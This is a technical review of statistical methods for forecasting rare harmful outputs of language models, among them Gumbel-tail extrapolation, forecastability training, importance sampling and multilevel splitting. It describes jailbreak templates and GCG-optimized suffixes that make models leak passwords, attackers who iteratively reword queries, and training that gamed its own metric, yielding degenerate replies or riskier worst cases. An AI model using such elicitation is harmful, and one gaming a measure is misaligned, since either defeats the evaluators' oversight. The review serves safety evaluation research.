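| Qwen3 | 8B | 26 |
| Qwen3 | 14B | 28 |
| Qwen3 | 32B | 19 |
| Gemma 3 | 270M | 55 |
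| Gemma 3 | 1B | 5 |
| Gemma 3 | 4B | 34 |
| Gemma 3 | 12B | 160 |
| Gemma 3 | 27B | 246 |

There is no consistent trend with model size. The test was also harsh. It used the worst deployment size for each model, which makes the errors look larger than they would at a size fixed in advance. The ten highest of 44 scores are also the top 23%, a share so large that it barely counts as a tail.

A separate analysis used Qwen3-0.6B and a similar blocklist score on a broader set of flagged prompts, with deployment sets ten times as large as the evaluation sets. The average error, in units of the tail's slope, was −2.5 with 1,000 evaluation prompts, +0.35 with 5,000 and +3.4 with 25,000. The same model and score therefore gave forecasts that were too low at one evaluation size and too high at another. For some WildChat scores, Schwarzer and Niekum suspect that a ceiling approached only by the deployment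 set made the forecasts too high, but their check at different evaluation sizes did not confirm this.

These results conflict with the impression given by Jones and colleagues' experiments, where the method's estimates were usually too high. A developer cannot safely assume that the method will err on the side of caution.

### Training the model to fit the line

Schwarzer and Niekum change the model so that the existing forecasting method works better on it, instead of improving the method itself. They call this forecastability training.

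It starts with many sets of queries that are each as large as an evaluation set and a deployment set combined. At every training step, the software splits each set at random into the two parts, fits the line to the ten highest evaluation scores, and compares the line with the highest deployment scores. The loss is

Σⱼ wⱼ·(forecast for n/j queries − j-th highest deployment score)².

The j-th highest of n scores is roughly the worst score in a deployment of n/j queries, so each rank can be used to check the forecast at a different deployment size. The weights wⱼ make every order of magnitude of deployment size count equally in the loss. Because the scores depend smoothly on the model's parameters, backpropagation can compute how to change the parameters to reduce the loss.

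Training a model to make the forecast more accurate can make the model less safe. If the forecast is too high, training can reduce the error by making the worst queries riskier. This happened in an early version of the password game, where a model must keep a secret password from users. The squared forecast error fell from 2.9 to 0.33, but the highest probability of leaking a password on held-out prompts rose from about 11% to over 50%.

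To prevent this, Schwarzer and Niekum added a mask that removes a score's contribution to the gradient whenever reducing the loss would raise that score. A deployment score therefore affects training only when the forecast is below it. Whether an evaluation score affects training depends on how moving that point would tilt the line. Scores can still rise, because all queries share the same parameters and lowering one score can raise another.

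The random splits matter as much as the mask. With the mask but only one fixed split per password, the leak probability fell sharply, while the forecast error more than doubled, from 2.9 to 6.4.

### The password game and the gridworld

The password game was built to include a rare, dangerous kind of query. Most prompts came from four families of jailbreak templates, but 0.32% had suffixes that an optimization algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), had tuned to make the untrained model reveal the password. An evaluation set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, and a deployment set of 891 about three. The score was based on the probability that the first token of the reply was the password. Schwarzer and Niekum trained Qwen3-0.6B on 33 passwords and tested it on seven others.

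The second experiment used an agent that crosses an 8-by-8 grid to reach a goal while avoiding traps. The score was the agent's expected regret, which is the best possible return minus the agent's average return. About 0.15% of layouts were full of traps and the rest had none, so a typical evaluation set of 96 layouts had no traps, while a deployment set of 1,920 had about three trap-filled layouts.

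The table compares forecastability training with two simpler remedies by how many times smaller each made the squared forecast error. Direct training lowers the risk on the same queries without regard to the forecast. Calibration leaves the model unchanged and corrects the forecasts with a linear formula fitted on the training sets.

| Method | Password game | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|
| Forecastability training | about 60 | 14 |
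| Forecastability training and calibration | about 75 | 52 |
| Direct training | below 6 | 15 |
| Direct training and calibration | below 6 | 26 |
| Calibration only | below 6 | 6 |

In the password game, training reduced the average squared error of the forecasts from 3.08 to 0.07. A typical forecast was off by a factor of nearly 60 before training and by a factor of less than two afterward. In the gridworld, forecastability training produced better forecasts than direct training only when combined with calibration. But it raised the agent's average return by 27%, compared with 18% for direct training.

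In both experiments, calibration gives two evaluation sets with the same scores the same corrected forecast, even if only one of their deployment sets contains a dangerous query.

Forecastability training gets around this mainly by making the dangerous queries less dangerous. The mask let training lower the score of the riskiest successful adversarial prompt in the deployment set 98.3% of the time when no such prompt had one of the ten highest evaluation scores, and 3.5% of the time when at least one did. By the end of training, the highest leak probability on held-out passwords had fallen by about 40 orders of magnitude. Direct training lowered it by about as much but damaged the model. The directly trained models each answered at most nine of 16 ordinary prompts normally, compared with at least 14 after forecastability training.

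It is less clear whether the main method makes tails straighter. Lowering the highest scores can also squeeze them together, and a narrower range gives smaller errors even if the tail is no straighter. On a harder version of the password game, the error fell by a factor of 185. But when Schwarzer and Niekum stretched the trained scores back to roughly their original spread, the error was about five times that of the untrained model. They consider the gain from compression valid and treat the rescaled figure only as a diagnostic. A developer who wants an accurate number may not care where the accuracy came from, but on this evidence little of the 185-fold gain came from a straighter tail.

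A gentler version of the training gives better evidence. It lets scores that have fallen rise back toward their original values, but not above them, and it penalizes changes in the scores' spread. The squared error fell by a factor of 4.4 in the harder password game and 3.2 on toxic WildChat prompts. After the same rescaling, the factors were 3.5 and 3.2, respectively. These gains are much smaller, but the model also changed far less.

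### Does training on the forecast spoil it as a measure?

A measure used as a training target can stop measuring what it was meant to. In the password game, a model could lower its score by saying something harmless first and revealing the password a few words later. Schwarzer and Niekum acknowledge this risk and recommend checking trained models with measurements that were not used in training.

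They made two such checks. In the first, they replaced the forecasting method with five others, including a generalized Pareto fit and lines through 5 or 20 points. The squared error was still at least 153 times smaller than before training, so the model had not just learned to fit one formula. In the second, they sampled 8,064 longer replies from each version of a 4B model. The untrained model leaked the password in 388 replies, 170 of them after the first token, while the trained model leaked it in none.

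The second check rules out the obvious evasion, but it cannot confirm the score's tiny probabilities. Even if all the replies were independent, seeing no leaks in 8,064 trials would show only that the leak rate is below about 0.04%.

This training went badly wrong in an earlier attempt on WildChat. To keep the model close to its original behavior, the researchers penalized changes at the first generated token. But that token opens the model's reasoning block, while the risk score used the first token of the visible reply. All 12 forecastability runs improved the forecast, and the worst-prompt probability fell by 47 to 83 orders of magnitude. However, every reply the researchers checked now began with two asterisks, and most sampled replies contained little else. Schwarzer and Niekum found the problem only by reading the replies, since the risk score and forecast error both looked excellent,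 and they do not count these runs as evidence for the method.

Forecastability training also requires deployment-sized sets of queries that already include the rare dangerous kind, which testers usually lack. The held-out passwords were tested with kinds of attack already seen in training. The method may suit a developer who needs many forecasts about known kinds of risk, but it offers no protection against a kind that nobody has thought to include.

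### When deployment queries come from elsewhere

Everything so far assumes that evaluation and deployment queries come from the same distribution. If they don't, the error gains another term, the gap between the two distributions' q curves at depth log n.

Comparing the two distributions as a whole cannot show that this gap is small. Suppose evaluation scores are exponential, so that the one-in-a-million score is 13.8. In deployment, two queries in a million are of a new kind that scores at least 23.8, so the one-in-a-million score is also at least 23.8. Yet two standard measures of the difference between distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence and the Wasserstein distance, are both at most 0.00005. Schwarzer and Niekum prove that such examples exist with an arbitrarily large gap and an arbitrarily small divergence.

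An assumption about the tail itself is more useful. If queries above any high level of risk are at most ten times as common in deployment as in the test, a tester can allow for the shift by forecasting for ten times as many queries. In the worked example, this raises the forecast for a million queries from 5.4% to 11%. The number ten is hard to justify, since the test contains no data at those levels.

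In the password game, Schwarzer and Niekum drew evaluation prompts only from the mildest family of jailbreaks and deployment prompts from the others. The squared error of the untrained model's forecasts rose from 3.1 to 13.8, a typical error of more than three orders of magnitude, and the forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases. Training with the same mismatch reduced the error by a factor of about 59, but this required samples from the deployment distribution, so it did not test an unforeseen shift.

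Jones and colleagues left such shifts to future work. They hope past queries will often resemble future ones and suggest using data from a small beta test, though they note that this doesn't account for changes over time.

Attackers who adapt cause a deeper problem, because each query depends on the replies to earlier ones, so the queries are not independent samples from any fixed distribution. In the worked example, a random query has about a one-in-100-billion chance of producing the behavior more often than not. But an attacker could start with the riskiest query in the test, which produces the behavior with probability p = 0.1%, and keep rewriting it. If each successful rewrite reduces −log p by 5%, p passes 50% after 45 of them.

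Optimization has a similar effect in the password game. The leak probability never exceeded 0.7% for prompts from the mildest family, but with optimized suffixes it exceeded 50% for 25 of the 40 passwords. The algorithm had tuned those suffixes against the untrained model, so the low scores after training are weak evidence of how well the trained model would resist new suffixes tuned against it.

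A tester could treat each complete attack, rather than each query, as one sample and record its probability of success. Extreme value theory would then apply again, but only if the tested attacks were a random sample of those the model will face.

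## How can one tell whether a fitted tail is trustworthy?

Software will return a tail index for almost any data, and a curve that fits the data closely can still be badly wrong when extrapolated. One safeguard is to decide which tests a fit must pass before looking at the results. Zhou did this to test whether two language models can be equally toxic on average and in their worst tenth of responses, yet differ in tail index. If so, evaluators who report only averages would miss that difference.

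The test covered four open models: Qwen2.5-3B, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and the larger Mistral-Nemo. Each model completed the same 30,000 prompts, and the Detoxify classifier rated every completion. Zhou fitted a generalized Pareto distribution to each model's highest ratings.

### Five checks set in advance

Zhou compared the tail indices of two models only if the pair passed all five checks.

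| Check | Requirement | Error it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Equal means | The 95% interval for the difference lies within ±0.10 | Crediting tail shape with a difference that the averages already show |
| Equal tail averages | The 95% interval for the difference between the means of the worst tenths lies within ±0.20 | Confusing a larger tail with a differently shaped one |
| Enough exceedances | At least 500 per model | Mistaking noise for a difference |
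| Goodness of fit | The Anderson–Darling test does not reject the generalized Pareto distribution at the 5% level | Reading an index off data that do not have this shape |
| Stability | Moving the threshold by two percentage points either way changes the index by less than 0.05 | Picking the threshold that gives the desired result |

The limits for the two averages are on the log-odds scale, where a shift of 0.10 raises a small toxicity rating by about 10%, for example from 0.0030 to 0.0033. Both checks require evidence that the models are similar. Requiring only that a test find no difference would be a much easier standard to meet, because differences are rarely detectable in a small sample.

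The Anderson–Darling test resembles the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test but gives more weight to the ends of the distribution. Statisticians have tabulated its cutoffs for generalized Pareto curves fitted to the data being tested, so using those cutoffs avoids the error in CLEVER's goodness-of-fit test.

The stability check uses a property of the generalized Pareto distribution. If this distribution describes the excesses above one threshold, it also describes those above any higher threshold, with the same tail index. *Automated threshold selection and associated inference uncertainty for univariate extremes* (2023) points out that the index should therefore be the same at every valid threshold.

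A pair that passed all five checks counted as different if the 95% intervals for the two indices did not overlap and the estimates differed by more than 0.10.

### How many samples a comparison needs

With k exceedances, the estimated tail index has a standard error of about (1 + ξ)/√k. The difference between two independent estimates has a standard error √2 times as large. To detect a true difference Δ 80% of the time with a two-sided test at the 5% level, Δ must be at least 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 of these standard errors. Solving for k gives Zhou's formula:

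k ≥ 2·(1.96 + 0.84)²·(1 + ξ)²/Δ² ≈ 15.7·(1 + ξ)²/Δ².

To detect a difference of Δ = 0.10 when ξ is near zero, each model needs about 1,570 exceedances. If the threshold keeps the top 5% of ratings, that takes 1,570/0.05 = 31,400 prompts per model. Detecting a difference of 0.05 would take four times as many. Zhou's limit of 30,000 prompts gives 1,500 exceedances, slightly fewer than required.

Meeting this number is necessary but not sufficient. The formula is for an ordinary significance test, and Zhou's rule is stricter because, if the true difference is exactly 0.10, about half of all estimates will fall below 0.10 and fail. In simulations with known tail indices, the rule detected a difference of 0.10 at most 46% of the time, and the detection rate reached 80% only for differences of about 0.15. The formula also assumes that the excesses follow a generalized Pareto distribution exactly,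 so it accounts for random error but not for error from a poorly chosen threshold or scale. Heavier tails raise the requirement, to about 5,700 exceedances for Δ = 0.10 at ξ = 0.9.

### Three false positives

A fitted tail can pass a goodness-of-fit test and still be unreliable because it is based on too few samples. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, Zhou added random noise to the numbers that represent the input text inside Qwen2.5-3B. The tail index rose from 0.69 without noise to 0.97 with a moderate amount, and the fits passed the Anderson–Darling test at every noise level, with p-values of at least 0.61. When Zhou repeated the comparison with 30,000 prompts, the two indices were nearly equal, at 0.907 and 0.916.

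The pilot had only 100 exceedances per condition. For indices near 0.8, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8·√(2/100) ≈ 0.25, so a difference of 0.28 could easily arise by chance. The fit test did not reveal this problem because many differently shaped curves fit 100 exceedances well enough.

Detoxify's ratings cannot exceed 1, and *Web Scale on a Budget* (2026) notes that a bounded quantity cannot have a positive tail index in the limit. Yet at the top 5% of ratings, the fitted indices for the four models ranged from 0.91 to 1.21. An index above 1 would imply an infinite average excess over the threshold. The Anderson–Darling test rejected the fits for three of the models but not for Qwen2.5-3B (p = 0.08). Raising the threshold from the top 5% to the top 1% changed Mistral-Nemo's index from 1.21 to −1.01.

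Zhou attributes these readings to the ratings' ceiling of 1. Among Mistral-Nemo's top 1% of ratings, 14% were above 0.9, and the classifier gave very different toxic texts almost the same rating. A short calculation, not in Zhou's paper, shows how one set of ratings can produce both positive and negative tail indices. Suppose the log-odds of the rating s have an exponential tail with scale β. When s is small, it is close to the exponential of its log-odds, so its tail follows a power law with index β. Near the ceiling, 1 − s shrinks exponentially as the log-odds grow, so the tail is bounded and has index −β.

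The logit transform, log(s/(1 − s)), fixed this by converting each rating to log-odds, which have no ceiling. At the top 1%, the four tail indices were then between −0.18 and 0.00, and every generalized Pareto fit passed the Anderson–Darling test. These indices describe the log-odds that one classifier assigns, so, like the earlier ones, they are not the only possible description of the tail of toxicity.

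Zhou then compared all six pairs of models at five thresholds, from the top 5% to the top 1%. Only one pair, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, met every requirement except stability, and it did so only at the top 3%. There, the two models' indices differed by 0.139, and their intervals did not overlap. But Qwen's index varied widely in a scan of many thresholds, with a standard deviation of 0.168, so the pair failed the stability check.

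Zhou reports that Qwen's index moved by more than 0.05 in both directions. However, the published values, 0.008 at the top 3% and −0.004 at the top 1%, differ by only 0.012, so the rejection must be based on the index at the top 5%.

The stability check can also reject good fits. If the tail is exactly exponential, the indices estimated from the top 3% of 30,000 ratings (900 exceedances) and the top 1% (300) differ by random error with a standard deviation of about √(1/300 − 1/900) ≈ 0.047. A tolerance of 0.05 would therefore reject about 30% of valid tails and about half of valid pairs of tails. Zhou describes the tolerance as heuristic. Scaling it to the expected random error would be better.

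### No pair passed

None of the six pairs passed at any of the five thresholds. Zhou used the top 1% for the final comparison, where five of the pairs failed the checks for equal averages. Mistral-Nemo's mean and tail average were 2.3 to 2.8 times those of the other models. The remaining pair, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.1-8B, had indices that differed by 0.095, with overlapping intervals. Halving or doubling the tolerances for equal averages did not change the outcome.

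This is weak evidence that tail indices never add information. It comes from one set of prompts and one comparable pair. The top 1% of 30,000 ratings is only 300 exceedances, below Zhou's minimum of 500. A sample of 300 can reliably detect only differences of about 0.23 or more. Zhou chose this threshold after seeing the results, because it was the only one at which all four fits passed the Anderson–Darling test. The stability check cannot run in full at this threshold because no threshold lies two percentage points higher.

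Zhou also rescored the same completions by how improbable their text was under another language model, a measure with no upper bound. The Anderson–Darling test rejected every fit at all three thresholds. Some of the highest scores went to stray JavaScript, end-of-text markers and strange instructions, so the tail mixed several kinds of text that no single curve describes.

The checks have therefore rejected false claims but have not yet confirmed a true one on real data. Zhou also warns that a researcher could produce a positive result through the same seemingly justified steps, changing the scale and then the threshold.

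### Quantile plots and stability plots

A quantile plot shows the sorted excesses against the values that the fitted distribution predicts for them. A good fit puts the points close to the diagonal, and a ceiling in the data makes them flatten at the top. To judge how far the points may stray, Belzile and Davison recommend simulating many samples from the fitted distribution, refitting it to each, and drawing a band that covers most of the results. Refitting accounts for the fact that the original distribution was fitted to the same data it is being checked against.

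A parameter-stability plot shows the estimated tail index, with its interval, for a range of thresholds. The analyst looks for the lowest threshold above which the index stays level. This takes judgment, because neighboring estimates can look similar merely because they share most of their data, and wide intervals can make almost any threshold seem acceptable. Belzile and Davison add that a level plot does not show that the curve fits the data, so a quantile plot is needed as well. Formal tests at each threshold do not remove the need for judgment, because the standard corrections for running many tests assume independent results, and these tests share data.

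One paper's main example is summer rainfall in Padua from 1878 to 2016. Fourteen procedures for choosing a threshold left between 34 and 663 rainy days above it, and the fitted tail index ranged from 0.07 to 0.24. Yet the estimated once-in-100-years rainfall varied only from 108 to 125 millimeters. Another 21 procedures, mostly built on an estimator that allows only heavy tails, gave estimates from 48 to 348 millimeters.

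The agreement among the first fourteen is encouraging, but it concerns a level that 139 summers of data are nearly enough to estimate directly. At a level a thousand times rarer, indices of 0.07 and 0.24 would give very different forecasts.

For a forecast, the useful plot shows the extrapolated quantile at each threshold. An analyst who needs a one-in-a-million level should check whether its estimate stays roughly constant as the threshold changes.

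### How fast the uncertainty grows

An extrapolated quantile needs a confidence interval, and analysts have three common ways to compute one. The delta method approximates the estimate as a linear function of the fitted parameters and adds the same margin on both sides. The bootstrap resamples the data many times, refits the tail to each sample, and uses the spread of the resulting estimates. Profile likelihood finds the best-fitting tail for each candidate value of the quantile and, for a 95% interval, keeps the values whose log-likelihood is within 1.92 of the overall maximum.

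The invented example from the start shows how the methods differ. Fifty of 1,000 samples exceed a threshold of 2, and the fitted tail has σ = 0.5 and ξ = 0. *Robust Estimators in Generalized Pareto Models* (2010) gives the large-sample variances and covariance of the two estimates. When ξ is zero, the variance of the estimated index is 1/k, that of the scale is 2σ²/k, and their covariance is −σ/k. Combining these with the quantile formula gives the standard error of the one-in-N level:

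(σ/√k)·ℓ·√(1 + (ℓ/2 − 1)²), where ℓ = log(N·k/m).

For distant levels, this grows with the square of ℓ, while the estimate grows in proportion to ℓ. The profile limits in the table are for a sample whose excesses match an exponential distribution perfectly. All the intervals ignore the smaller uncertainty about how often samples exceed the threshold.

| N | Estimated one-in-N level | 95% interval, delta method | Upper limit, profile likelihood | Delta interval if ξ is known to be 0 |
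|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.96 | 3.21 to 4.71 | 5.7 | 3.41 to 4.50 |
| 10,000 | 5.11 | 3.10 to 7.12 | 12 | 4.25 to 5.97 |
| 100,000 | 6.26 | 2.23 to 10.28 | 28 | 5.08 to 7.44 |
| 1,000,000 | 7.41 | 0.63 to 14.19 | 66 | 5.91 to 8.91 |

From the edge of the sample to a level 1,000 times rarer, the estimate nearly doubles, but the delta-method interval becomes nine times wider. The interval's lower limit also falls as the event becomes rarer, when it should rise, and at the rarest level it is below the threshold that 50 samples exceeded. *Inference for extreme values under threshold-based stopping rules* (2019) warns of such contradictions and uses profile likelihood instead.

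The profile likelihood upper limit of 66 is far above the delta method's 14 because a slightly heavier tail fits the 50 excesses almost as well but predicts much larger values beyond them. *Profile Likelihood Intervals for Quantiles in Extreme Value Distributions* (2010) also reports that symmetric intervals tend to underestimate large quantiles when samples are small or moderate. *Extreme Conformal Prediction* (Pasche, Lam and Engelke, 2025) finds that profile likelihood usually captures the lopsided uncertainty best, although software sometimes struggles to find the upper limit.

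Studies disagree about how reliable the bootstrap is. The 2019 work on stopping rules found that its intervals missed the true value too often. However, *Consistency of full-sample bootstrap for estimating high-quantile, tail probability, and tail index* (2020) found that the bootstrap did better than the normal approximation in simulations of tail probabilities. Pasche and colleagues consider it reliable in many cases but not always conservative enough at the upper end.

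Endpoints are even harder to estimate, because the estimate u − σ/ξ goes to infinity as ξ approaches zero from below. If the data are compatible with ξ = 0, a valid interval for the endpoint has no upper limit. *Socio-demographic inequalities in the maximum human lifespan* (2026) warns that the delta method can fail when ξ is near zero or exceedances are few. The paper used the method for its own estimates of maximum lifespan, but it had more than 20,000 exceedances.

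Assuming ξ = 0 makes the delta interval 4.5 times narrower at the one-in-a-million level, as the last column of the table shows.

### Back-testing

Intervals account only for random error within the chosen model. A tester can check whether the model itself extrapolates well by holding out part of the data and forecasting it from the rest, as Jones and colleagues did. Someone with 1,000 queries might fit the model to 100 of them, forecast the highest score among the other 900, and repeat this with many random splits.

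Such a test supports extrapolation only as far as it covered, which here is a factor of nine. Angell and colleagues used 30% of 7,725 queries to predict the chance that at least one query in a larger set would exceed a given level of risk, and found the predictions reliable on the other 70%. But the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first. The queries were also 25 rewordings of each of 309 requests, so a split that ignored this would put versions of the same request in both sets and make the forecast easier.

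Repeated splits are less informative than they look, because they all reuse the same 1,000 queries and miss any kind of request not among them.

### Applying the checks to both methods

The checks for equal averages matter only when someone compares two models. The other checks apply to CLEVER's fit of 500 batch maxima and to the Gumbel-tail method's line fitted through ten scores.

| Check | 500 batch maxima | Line through ten scores |
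|---|---|---|
| Enough data | Can pass | Fails |
| Goodness of fit | Can pass with the wrong endpoint | Can hardly fail |
| Stability | Can pass with the wrong endpoint | Fails often from noise alone |
| Useful interval | Usually fails for the endpoint | Depends on fixing the tail index |
| Held-out data | Can refute the endpoint but not confirm it | Mixed results so far |

Five hundred maxima are enough to estimate the tail index to within a few hundredths. A quantile plot with simulated bands would be a fairer test than the one Weng and colleagues used. To check stability, a user could merge the batches in pairs, which gives 250 maxima, each taken over 2,048 points, and fit the tail again. If the fit is stable, the index and endpoint should stay the same.

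A fit can pass all of these checks and still give a worthless endpoint. For example, if the gradient norms had a normal tail, the fit would estimate a finite endpoint even though none exists. Doubling the batch size would change the effective index by less than 0.01, which is too small to detect with 250 maxima, so the fit would look good and stable.

If the interval for the index reaches zero, the interval for the endpoint has no upper limit, and the interval for the CLEVER score extends down to zero. A user could test the fit more directly on new samples, for example by fitting the first 50 batches and checking whether any gradient norm in the other 450 exceeds the fitted endpoint. A single larger norm proves the estimate too low, but finding none does not confirm it.

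The line is fitted to ten scores, half the minimum of 20 exceedances that Belzile and Davison suggest. Ten are too few to test the assumption that the tail index is zero, because the standard error of the index is about 1/√10 ≈ 0.32. A straight-looking plot is also weak evidence of a good fit. Sorted scores always rise with their depths, so almost any ten will lie near some line. If the tester estimates each elicitation probability from 100 responses, the scores can take only a few distinct values, and standard fit tests do not account for this rounding.

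A tester can vary the number of fitted points, say from 5 to 50, and see how much the forecast changes. The forecast is likely to change a lot even when the tail is perfectly straight, because the slope of a ten-point fit has a random error of about a third of its value.

Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts are sensitive to which queries are in the evaluation set, and they leave uncertainty estimates to future work. The formulas above give a rough estimate of that uncertainty. In the earlier worked forecast, ten scores from 1,000 queries put the one-in-a-million elicitation probability at 5.4%. If the tail index is known to be zero, a maximum-likelihood fit would give a 95% interval from about 0.3% to 24%, and a least-squares line is somewhat noisier. If the index also has to be estimated, the interval runs from practically zero to about 80%. Large-sample formulas are crude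 for ten points, but a more careful calculation would not make the forecast reliable.

Trust in the Gumbel-tail method depends more on back-testing than on any check of the fit. Its forecasts were far too low on the real user prompts that Schwarzer and Niekum used, so a developer would need to repeat the back-test for each new source of queries.

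## When is it better to sample rare failures than to extrapolate to them?

Extrapolating to unseen failures assumes that the tail of the distribution keeps its observed shape beyond the data. Rare-event sampling avoids this assumption. The tester changes the sampling so that failures become common, counts them, and then corrects the count for the change.

Ordinary random sampling also needs no assumption about the tail, but it is slow. To estimate a failure probability p to within about 10%, a tester has to see about 100 failures, which takes about 100/p samples. If one response in a million is a failure, that means 100 million responses.

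### Importance sampling

Let p(x) be the probability of an input or response x in deployment, and let F(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 otherwise. In importance sampling, the tester draws x₁, …, x_k from a different distribution q, under which failures are more common, and gives each sample the weight p(x)/q(x):

P(failure) = Σ p(x)·F(x) = Σ q(x)·[p(x)/q(x)]·F(x) ≈ (1/k)·Σᵢ [p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)]·F(xᵢ).

The estimate is correct on average as long as q gives some probability to every failure that p can produce.

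Suppose a model complies with a request in one response out of 1,000 and otherwise refuses, and 20% of the compliant responses are harmful. The probability of harm is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, and a test of 1,000 ordinary responses has an 82% chance of finding no harmful ones. The tester instead samples from an altered model that complies half the time but is otherwise the same. To correct for the extra compliance, the tester weights each compliant response by 0.001/0.5 = 0.002. About 100 of 1,000 responses from the altered model are harmful, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002/1,000 = 0.0002, with a random error of about 9.5%. Ordinary sampling would need about 550,000 responses to be as precise.

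If one refusal in 1,000 also includes something harmful, the true probability rises to about 0.0012. The altered model refuses less often than the original, so it produces fewer of these harmful refusals, and 1,000 responses have a 61% chance of containing none. The estimate is then still about 0.0002, one sixth of the true value. If one does appear, its weight of about 2 raises the estimate to 0.0022. The estimates average to the true probability over many tests, but most individual estimates are too low, and the tester can't tell this from the sample.

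### A contest on small language models

Wu and Hilton compared importance sampling with extrapolation on language models of one, two and four layers. The inputs were random strings of tokens from eight distributions, such as English words or hexadecimal characters. A "failure" meant that the model ranked an arbitrary target token first as the next token, which is harmless in itself. They chose targets whose probabilities were between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and established the true values with 4.3 billion runs of the model for each distribution. Each method could then use only 65,536 runs to estimate these probabilities.

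One importance sampler used gradients to favor input tokens that raise the target's logit, treating each position separately. A second took a random walk through whole inputs, so it could also find combinations of tokens that raise the logit only when they appear together.

Both extrapolation methods used the network's activity on ordinary inputs. The simpler one fitted a normal distribution to the gap between the target's logit and the highest logit, then calculated how often the gap would reach zero. The other split the network's final internal state into two uncorrelated parts and assumed they were independent. Under that assumption, it could pair the first part of any sample with the second part of any other, producing n² synthetic samples from n real ones.

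Both importance samplers beat both extrapolation methods on average. The normal fit was barely better than guessing the same constant for every target. Position-by-position sampling did best on the smaller models and the random walk did best on the larger ones, which Wu and Hilton attribute to larger models being more sensitive to combinations of tokens. Their measure of error, p/q − log(p/q) − 1 for an estimate q of a true probability p, is larger for underestimates than for overestimates by the same factor. The error is 6.7 for an estimate ten times too low and 1.4 for one ten times too high.

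The result is weaker evidence against extreme value theory than it may seem, because neither extrapolation method fitted a tail to the extreme samples. The normal fit used all the samples, as did the log-normal baseline that the Gumbel-tail method beat. Wu and Hilton also recalibrated every method before scoring it, using a curve fitted to the true probabilities of other targets. A tester would not have those probabilities in practice.

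Importance sampling has to find at least one failure, and sometimes no search can. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that outputs the 256-bit SHA-256 hash of its input. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that produces a chosen hash, but treating the output as random gives a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶. Search would also fail on a model that misbehaved only when given a secret passphrase, although a tail fitted to ordinary inputs would miss that failure too.

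Eshra and colleagues cite several follow-ups from 2026. Cao and colleagues worked on better importance samplers for the same problem, and Kim and colleagues worked on measuring the few errors that models still make on school mathematics tests.

### How often does a model respond harmfully?

Importance weights are easy to calculate when the response is random, because a language model assigns a probability to every response it could give. Angell and colleagues use this to estimate the elicitation probability of a single query. They sample responses from a version of the model altered to be less safe, use a classifier to identify the harmful ones, and weight those by the ratio of the two models' probabilities.

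A stronger alteration produces harmful responses more often, but they resemble the original model's responses less, so the importance weights vary more. Angell and colleagues therefore blend the altered model with the original and use a tenth of the queries to choose the blend that should give the smallest error. Blending also ensures that any response the original can give remains possible.

On 313 harmful requests, estimates from 1,000 weighted samples per request generally agreed with estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. For probabilities around one in 10,000, 500 weighted samples were enough. On 20 innocent questions that invite flattery and 20 that invite made-up facts, weighted sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it reduces computation by less than that because the original model must also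 process each response to supply its probability.

The benchmark is unreliable for the rarest behavior. If a failure has a probability of one in 10,000, a set of 10,000 ordinary responses contains one on average and often none. Some published estimates are as low as five in a trillion, which is far too low to check in the experiments.

That lowest figure is for one request to Phi-4. The most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the estimate to 0.15%, which is 300 million times higher. The largest of 25 noisy estimates tends to be too high, but ordinary sampling confirmed that rewording matters. In a check on 100 requests with 100 responses each, Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the original requests and to 61% of their riskiest rewordings. A precise estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to the risk from other wordings of the same request.

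The back-test in which Angell and colleagues predicted the worst-query risk for unseen rewordings relied on the usual formula for a maximum. If F(τ) is the share of queries with an elicitation probability of at most τ, then

P(at least one of n queries exceeds τ) = 1 − F(τ)ⁿ.

They present this as an application of extreme value theory, but their appendix shows that they did not fit a tail distribution. They computed F directly from the roughly 2,300 queries in the evaluation set. If exactly one of those exceeds τ, the formula gives a 90% chance that at least one of the other 5,400 does. For any τ above the highest measured value, F is 1 and the predicted chance is zero, even for a billion queries. The accurate predictions therefore support the estimates for individual queries, but they are not evidence that anyone can extrapolate beyond the worst query in a test.

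### Multilevel splitting

Importance sampling gets harder when x has many parts, because the full weight is a product of many factors. Suppose the logarithm of each pixel's factor varies independently by about 0.1. For a 784-pixel image, the logarithm of the full weight varies by 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, so typical weights differ by a factor of about 16. For the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, typical weights differ by a factor of about 250, so a few samples dominate the estimate.

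For this reason Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, chose multilevel splitting, which uses no weights. It needs a score s(x) that rises toward failure and reaches zero when failure occurs. For an image classifier, minus the smallest margin over any rival class will do. With levels L₁ < L₂ < … < L_K = 0,

P(s ≥ 0) = P(s ≥ L₁) · P(s ≥ L₂, given s ≥ L₁) · … · P(s ≥ 0, given s ≥ L_{K−1}).

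Six factors of 0.1 make one in a million, so the tester never has to look for anything rarer than one in ten. The algorithm chooses the levels as it goes:

1. Draw N inputs at random and compute their scores.
2. Set the next level at the score that the top tenth reach, or at zero if that is lower.
3. Discard the inputs below the level and copy the others until there are N again.
4. Move each copy by a random walk that follows the original distribution but rejects any step below the level.
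5. Repeat from step 2 until the level is zero, and multiply the fractions that passed.

Webb and colleagues used this to estimate the share of inputs around an image that the network misclassifies. That share is a volume, whereas CLEVER estimates a distance. Both can be tiny for the same image if it has an adversarial example very close by that random noise would almost never hit.

In the first test, a network with six inputs predicted whether two vehicles would collide. Formal verification had established that 172 of 500 properties could fail. Splitting found a failure for each of the 172, typically in about three seconds. Ordinary sampling took three minutes to check ten billion points and missed eight of the rarest failures. Neither method reported a failure for the other 328 properties. On a DenseNet with about two million parameters, splitting took 5 to 15 minutes per estimate, while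 ordinary sampling took about an hour. The two methods agreed wherever failures were common enough to compare.

The random walks take most of the computation. In the collision test, each of 10,000 points took 1,000 steps per level, so a single level required ten million runs of the network. Small networks run fast enough for this, but a chatbot that takes several seconds to respond does not.

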